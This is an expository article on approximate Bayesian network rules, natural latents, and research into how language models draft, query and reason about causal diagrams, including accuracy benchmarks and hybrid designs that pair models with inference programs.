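error = average of log2 [P(x1, ..., xn) / product of P(xi | parents of xi)]

This is the sum of the errors in the expert's statements, so the chain A → B → C → D above has an error of 0.03 bits. Their main rules are:

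| Rule | What it permits | Error in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | If one distribution fits a diagram exactly and another is close to it, use the diagram for the second one too. | At most the distance between the two distributions |
| Bookkeeping | Replace a diagram with one that it implies, for example by adding an arrow. | No larger than before |
| Frankenstein | Build a new diagram by taking each variable's parents from any of the original diagrams. | At most the sum of the diagrams' errors |
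| Stitching | Join two diagrams that share some variables, if the shared variables separate the rest. | At most the sum of the errors in the two diagrams and in the separation |

The Frankenstein rule combines the two pavement experts' diagrams in one step. We take the second expert's parents for wetness (none) and the first expert's parent for slipperiness (wetness). The experts agree about the season and rain. The result is W → X and Y → Z, the same diagram we derived from the contraction axiom. If each expert's diagram has an error of 0.02 bits, the combined diagram has an error of at most 0.04 bits.

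The rule requires an order of the variables in which no arrow in any of the diagrams points backwards. The two diagrams of the coins and the bell have no such order, because the bell must come last in one and the second coin must come last in the other. If we ignored this requirement and took the bell's parents from the second diagram and the second coin's parents from the first, the result would have no arrows, which would wrongly imply that the coins and the bell are completely independent.

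Stitching is useful when the experts know about different things. For example, one might draw a diagram of a control system and another a diagram of its surroundings, with the sensors and actuators appearing in both. The rule also requires a common order, and no shared variable may have unshared parents in both diagrams.

The transfer rule gives a short proof of Kenig's bound. Multiplying the tables of an approximate diagram together gives a new distribution that fits the diagram exactly, so every independence that d-separation finds holds exactly in it. The distance from the true distribution to the new one is the diagram's error, so each of these independences holds in the true distribution with at most that error.

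Such rules are easy to get wrong. Wentworth and Lorell originally included one that allowed variables to be reordered whenever arrows joined every pair of them. They corrected it after a reader helped find the mistake. In the chain rain → wet → slippery, the faulty rule allowed reversing the second arrow. That makes wetness a collider, so the new diagram wrongly implies that rain is independent of slipperiness.

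A commenter on the post asked whether all rules of this kind could be classified. The rules are sound, but Li's theorem shows that no list of rules a program could apply can yield every true conclusion. If a complete list existed, a program could apply its rules in every possible order while also searching for counterexamples. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the program would decide every case, which Li proved impossible.

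### When two experts use different concepts

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, apply these rules to two experts who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when an expert can be sure that one of their concepts can be expressed in terms of the other expert's concepts, whatever those are. The experts might be a human and an AI system, or a scientist who holds an old theory and one who holds a new theory.

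Their answer is that the first expert's concept must be a natural latent, which means that it meets two conditions:

- The observations are independent given the concept.
- Each observation by itself determines the concept.

Temperature roughly meets both conditions for two separate parts of a gas. We can estimate it accurately from either part, and once we know it, learning the details of one part doesn't help us predict the details of the other.

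Suppose the second expert's latent also makes the observations independent. We can calculate the first expert's concept from either observation, so the concept must be independent of itself given the second expert's latent. Only a constant is independent of itself, so the second expert's latent fixes the value of the first expert's concept. The second condition is also necessary, because the second expert might use one of the observations as a latent, and the first expert's concept would then have to be a function of that observation.

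If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result, which Wentworth and Lorell prove by manipulating diagrams and adding up the errors. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias. The second batch predicts the majority in the first almost perfectly, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. According to their theorem, the bias determines that majority to within twice that, about 0.12 bits. A more careful calculation, which they leave as an exercise, halves the bound.

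Many pairs of observations have no exact natural latent. For example, two fair coins that land the same way 60% of the time aren't independent. But every combination of results is possible, so the only variable that can be determined from either coin alone is a constant.

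## Language models that draw and query diagrams

A language model can now play the expert's part and draft a diagram from a written description. Most systems that use one this way share a design:

1. The language model reads the text and lists the variables that bear on the question.
2. It proposes arrows between them, and sometimes the probabilities too.
3. A person or a statistical test checks the diagram.
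4. A separate program calculates answers from it.

The fourth step is there because language models are unreliable at updating probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares models' beliefs with the exact probabilities as experimental results come in. With reasoning switched off, the models' beliefs drifted far from the correct probabilities after only a few experiments. Switching reasoning on narrowed the gap.

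### A system that builds a diagram for each story

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, describe a system meant to imitate how people reason about unfamiliar situations. They tested it on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Suppose a story says that Maya beat Tom in a canoe race, and asks how strong Maya is. The system works as follows:

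1. The language model turns the result and the question into lines of code, with placeholders for variables that it hasn't defined yet.
2. It writes out background knowledge, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster.
3. Alongside this, it lists the variables and what each depends on. Here strength affects speed, and speed affects the result.
4. It writes a program that gives every variable a probability distribution.
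5. A general inference procedure takes the result as given and calculates how strong Maya probably is.

At each stage before the last, the model produces several candidates, and a language model scores them and keeps the best. The diagram is not checked by a person or against data.

If someone adds that Tom had a sprained wrist, the system has to draw a new diagram in which the injury is a second cause of the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maya is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that she beats a healthy Tom 80% of the time if strong and 40% if weak. Her win makes it 67% likely that she is strong. Against an injured Tom, she wins 95% of the time if strong and 85% if weak, so the same win makes it only 53% likely that she is strong. The program needs no separate rule for this effect, called explaining away, because it follows from the two arrows into the result.

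In one experiment, people with no special knowledge supplied extra facts of this kind. Across the experiments, the system's answers matched human judgements better than those of the same language model working alone, whether or not that model wrote out its reasoning. Comparing answers with human judgements is a fair test of a theory about human thinking, but it doesn't show that the diagrams were correct, since people can be wrong in the same way.

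*ANCHOR* leaves fewer choices to the language model. The arrows always run from the outcome to a few hidden variables, and from those to the observed factors, so the model only picks the hidden variables and assigns factors to each.

### How accurately models draw arrows

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, took six published networks and asked 12 open-weight models, for every ordered pair of variables, whether the first directly causes the second. This took about 2.5 million questions. The table gives average results for the five larger models, which have 31 to 72 billion parameters:

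| Network | Share of proposed arrows that were in the network | Share of the network's arrows that the models found |
|---|---|---|
| Chest clinic (7 variables) | 61% | 83% |
| COVID | 41% | 55% |
| River status | 22% | 60% |
| Hepar II | 9% | 59% |
| Coal gasifier | 7% | 51% |
| Munin1 (186 variables) | 2% | 48% |

The models draw far too many arrows. Over all 12, they drew an arrow from the first variable to the second in 40% of the pairs in which the first affects the second only through others, 36% of the pairs in which the real arrow runs the other way, and 28% of the remaining unconnected pairs. They are evidently better at detecting that two variables are related than at identifying how.

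A reversed arrow does more harm than an extra one, because it leads to wrong answers about the effects of actions. An extra arrow only removes an independence assumption, though we can learn very little from a diagram with nearly every possible arrow. The arrows can also form a loop, because nothing in the test prevented one.

Asking the models how sure they were didn't help much, because they gave at least 80% confidence to more than four-fifths of the wrong arrows between related variables. Agreement among five styles of question was a better guide. When Kumar and colleagues required 80% agreement, the larger models' diagrams lost 45% of their arrows, and the share of correct ones rose from 25% to 33%. Making a model choose between the two directions and no arrow brought no consistent improvement. When asked this way about Munin1, one model with 70 billion parameters drew an arrow between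 91% of the unconnected pairs.

A published network is one group's judgement, so some of the arrows counted as wrong may be defensible. The study also leaves out the strongest current models, which may do considerably better.

### Remembering diagrams or working them out

The chest-clinic network has appeared in textbooks since 1988 under the name Asia, and language models have trained on those textbooks. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports a test in which gpt-5-nano was given only the names of networks and asked for their arrows. Its answer for Asia was almost perfect, omitting only the variable "tuberculosis or lung cancer". For Property, it listed 25 variables, of which two were right, and for Alarm it returned an empty list. Kumar and colleagues found signs that five of the 12 models they tested were familiar with the chest-clinic network, but no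 signs of familiarity with the other five networks.

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, collected four diagrams that experts published after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if a model finds every arrow and adds no false ones. Given a network's name and variables, GPT-4 scored 1 on Asia and two other small textbook networks, and 0 on all four new ones. A more elaborate method of questioning a language model scored 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on a new diagram of Alzheimer's disease.

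Novelty may not explain the whole drop. The five experts who drew the Alzheimer's diagram disagreed substantially, so the final version kept any arrow that at least two of them supported. A sixth expert would probably also have scored well below 1.

Srivastava and colleagues combined the model's proposal with the PC algorithm, which uses d-separation in reverse, inferring the diagram from independencies in the data. The algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables, removes a line when the data show that the two are independent given some others, and then works out which arrows must meet head to head. The combination scored 0.67 on the Alzheimer's diagram, higher than either method alone.

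Another way to separate memory from reasoning is to keep the problem and change the names. CLadder, a benchmark from 2023, contains yes-or-no questions about observing, acting and what would have happened otherwise. GPT-4 originally answered 62% correctly. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X1 and X2 and left the diagram and the numbers unchanged. On questions about actions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 62% to 54%. Nine larger open-weight models, the biggest with 671 billion parameters, lost nearly 7 points on average. The small models lost most on subjects where people hold strong prior beliefs, such as vaccines.

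On questions about observations, the small models' accuracy didn't fall with the new names, but it had little room to fall because it was only 51% with the original names, about chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that the new names hadn't simply made everything harder, though Yu and Zhou take it as proof. The main tests also took each model's immediate yes or no, with no room for working. They show how much models rely on familiar words when they answer at once, but not what they can work out.

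### Answering structural questions unaided

Corr2Cause, another early benchmark, is closer to the questions that d-separation answers. Each item lists which variables are correlated and which are independent given others, then gives a causal claim to judge. The claim counts as true only if it holds in every diagram that fits the list. In the sprinkler network, for example, "wet causes slippery" would be true, but "season causes rain" would not, because the list also fits a diagram in which the arrow between season and rain is reversed. When the benchmark appeared, models trained on its questions did well, but not when the variables were renamed.

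Newer models do much better. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, tested several on 1,162 of these questions. The right answer to 982 of them is "no", so the paper reports F1 on the "yes" answers, on a scale of 0 to 100. Every model received instructions for the PC algorithm, and in the second method it also had to write out the diagram in a fixed format before answering.

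| Model | Instructions only | Diagram written out first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.4 | 88.6 |

In a single run with the middle model, writing the same analysis as ordinary prose lowered the score from 73.0 to 67.6.

In one failure, during 47,000 characters of reasoning in prose, the model concluded that knowing A would open the path B → E ← A → D because "A is a collider". The collider on this path is E. Both arrows at A point away from it, so knowing A blocks the path. The mistake led the model to rule out the arrow from A to D, and then to conclude that A and C had no common effect, although D was one. The model answered correctly when it wrote the diagram down first.

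Most of the remaining errors occurred when the model built the diagram. On 128 questions, replacing the model's diagrams with correct ones raised accuracy from 93% to 97%. The whole gain came from six questions for which the model had produced no usable diagram.

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) argues that such failures come from "a fundamental geometric obstruction" in how the models learn, which neither scale nor better prompts can remove. That claim is hard to reconcile with these results, at least for diagrams of five or six variables, where changing the format removed a large share of the errors. Still, a conventional program makes no errors on these questions, and one such program supplied the reference diagrams.

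Models can also propose answers for a program to check. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) tests this with the back-door criterion. A common way to improve a model's answer is to ask many times and take the most frequent reply, but this can fail when an effect has several valid adjustment sets. For the sprinkler's effect on wet pavement, adjusting for either season or rain is enough, so correct replies split the vote and a wrong one can win. A program that tests each reply against the diagram avoids this problem. The paper points out that a graph algorithm could solve the task by itself once it has the diagram.

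The strongest models appear more often in tests that start from data. *CausalDS* (2026) sets causal problems for data-science agents. On its realistic tasks with an instrument, like the letter recommending a pill, GPT-6 scored 95%, against an average of 52% for the 12 models tested. On one harder set, GPT-6 scored 79%, slightly below a DeepSeek model's 81%.

### A query language with a structural layer

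For a program to answer questions about a belief network, people and language models need a precise way to ask them. *BayesL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2025) presents a logic with three layers, for calculating probabilities, comparing them with thresholds, and asking about structure. The program answers questions in the third layer from the arrows alone.

Their example is a network about a student. Intelligence and the difficulty of a course affect the grade, intelligence also affects the score on an admissions test, and the grade affects how strong a recommendation letter is. One sample query joins a numerical question to a structural one:

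P(Let = strong | Gra = high) ≥ 0.8 ∧ IDP(Int, Let | Gra)

One query is whether a high grade gives at least an 80% chance of a strong letter and whether intelligence is independent of the letter given the grade. Checking the first part requires the letter's probability table. The second part is true whatever the tables contain, because the grade blocks the only path between intelligence and the letter.

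BayesL also defines "X influences Y" as the failure of such an independence. The name promises too much, since the numbers may still cancel.

Users can change a table entry inside a query to explore a hypothetical case. In another sample query, a user asks whether a strong letter after a high grade would become more than 70% likely if intelligent students got high grades in difficult courses 90% of the time. The change can't affect the answer, because once we know that the grade is high, only the letter's own table matters. The test by Geiger and colleagues for necessary tables would show this. A query language that ran the test first could warn users when the network's structure alone rules out any effect from their change.

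### Rules as causal knowledge

Wong and colleagues' system stores its knowledge as a program. Rules such as "wet if the sprinkler is on" and "wet if it rains" also record context-specific independences, which a diagram's arrows can't show.

Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, ask when such rules can be read causally. Under that reading, the rule "smoking causes carrying matches with probability 0.8" implies that finding matches on people is evidence that they smoke, but that giving them matches won't make them start. The paper proves that the usual interpretation of one rule language, ProbLog, supports this reading unless the rules contain a loop that passes through a "not".

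Such loops occur in ordinary life. Anna and Kilian are drinking tea when the doorbell rings, and each will answer it if the other doesn't. A belief network can't represent this, because each person's action depends on the other's. Treating the two rules as weighted constraints with no direction gives a probability of 4/13 that both people go to the door, which doesn't match the story. Rückschloß and Weitkämper propose a meaning for the rules under which exactly one person answers, and each is equally likely to do so.

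However, the theorems that justify d-separation assume a diagram without loops, so a reader can't simply apply the rule to Anna and Kilian.

### What an absent path guarantees

The main argument for adding explicit structure is that people can inspect it. If a belief network has no active path from one variable to another, the first can't affect the program's conclusion about the second. A language model's written reasoning doesn't provide this assurance, because it may omit something that affected the model's answer.

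Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, makes this case for decisions such as who receives a welfare benefit. In the proposed design, experts draw the network from the law before anyone applies, with arrows from employment, income, residence and past contributions to eligibility, and one from employment to income. A language model reads each application and suggests values, which the network treats as uncertain evidence. If the file seems to show both unemployment and a regular income, the program detects the conflict and prompts the model to recheck the income. Rejected applicants could see which variable counted against them and challenge it. The example is hypothetical, and Leonelli lists the link between language and variables as an unsolved problem.

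For 192 questions, Sun and colleagues replaced the language model's diagram with a valid one that implied the opposite answer. The model changed its answer in 90% of cases when they hid the original list of facts, but followed the false diagram in only 28% when it could also see those facts. Not following the false diagram may be sensible, but it means that the diagram did not control the answer, whereas a program that reads only the diagram must answer from it.

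The guarantee covers only that program. If a language model leaves Tom's wrist out of the diagram, the program will still calculate correctly from the diagram, but the result will overstate Maya's strength. Leonelli accepts this point and warns that a badly drawn network gives reasoning that is "internally coherent but normatively wrong". Officials may trust such reasoning more than a chatbot's opinion because it looks orderly.

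We can apply d-separation to the whole system to see where the guarantee stops. The benefit network has no variable for the applicant's name. But the name is in the file, the model reads the file, and its reading supplies the values:

- name → model's reading → values in the network → decision

This path is active. The network can't rule out an influence that arrives through its own inputs, so someone has to test for it, for example by changing the names in real files and checking whether the values change.

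When a system draws a new diagram for each case, the model has read the evidence before it chooses the variables and arrows, so its reading can also influence the diagram. Leonelli's design prevents this by fixing the network in advance. It also lets the program set a variable aside only after checking against the network that the variable is irrelevant, so a careless reading can't remove the one variable that would have revealed the mistake.

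### Keeping several diagrams in play

A system could also avoid committing to one diagram. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed something similar on a much larger scale, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would represent their uncertainty explicitly.

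The sprinkler network shows why this could be safer. Of the three diagrams that fit the observations, two give a 50% chance of rain after someone switches the sprinkler on, and the third gives 32%. A system that had settled on the third would be confidently wrong. A system that gave all three equal weight would answer 44%, and it could report that the diagrams give different answers.

Considering several theories protects against a wrong one only if a better one is on the list. If every theory omits the same variable, they will agree with one another and all be mistaken. Listing every possible diagram isn't feasible, because ten variables allow about four billion billion of them. A learned system would have to choose which ones to consider, and nobody can tell from the diagrams it produces why it chose them.

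*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* describes a modest system with a similar division of work, though it isn't a version of Scientist AI. A separate program holds the candidate diagrams and their probabilities, and the language model only answers questions such as whether one variable would change if someone set another.

For the sprinkler example, two questions are enough: would switching the sprinkler on change the season, and would making it rain change the season? If the model's answer to both is no, and we assume that each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the probability of the original diagram rises from 33% to 82%.

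The calculation treats the two answers as independent evidence. But a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every related answer, and each further question would then raise the program's confidence in the wrong diagram.
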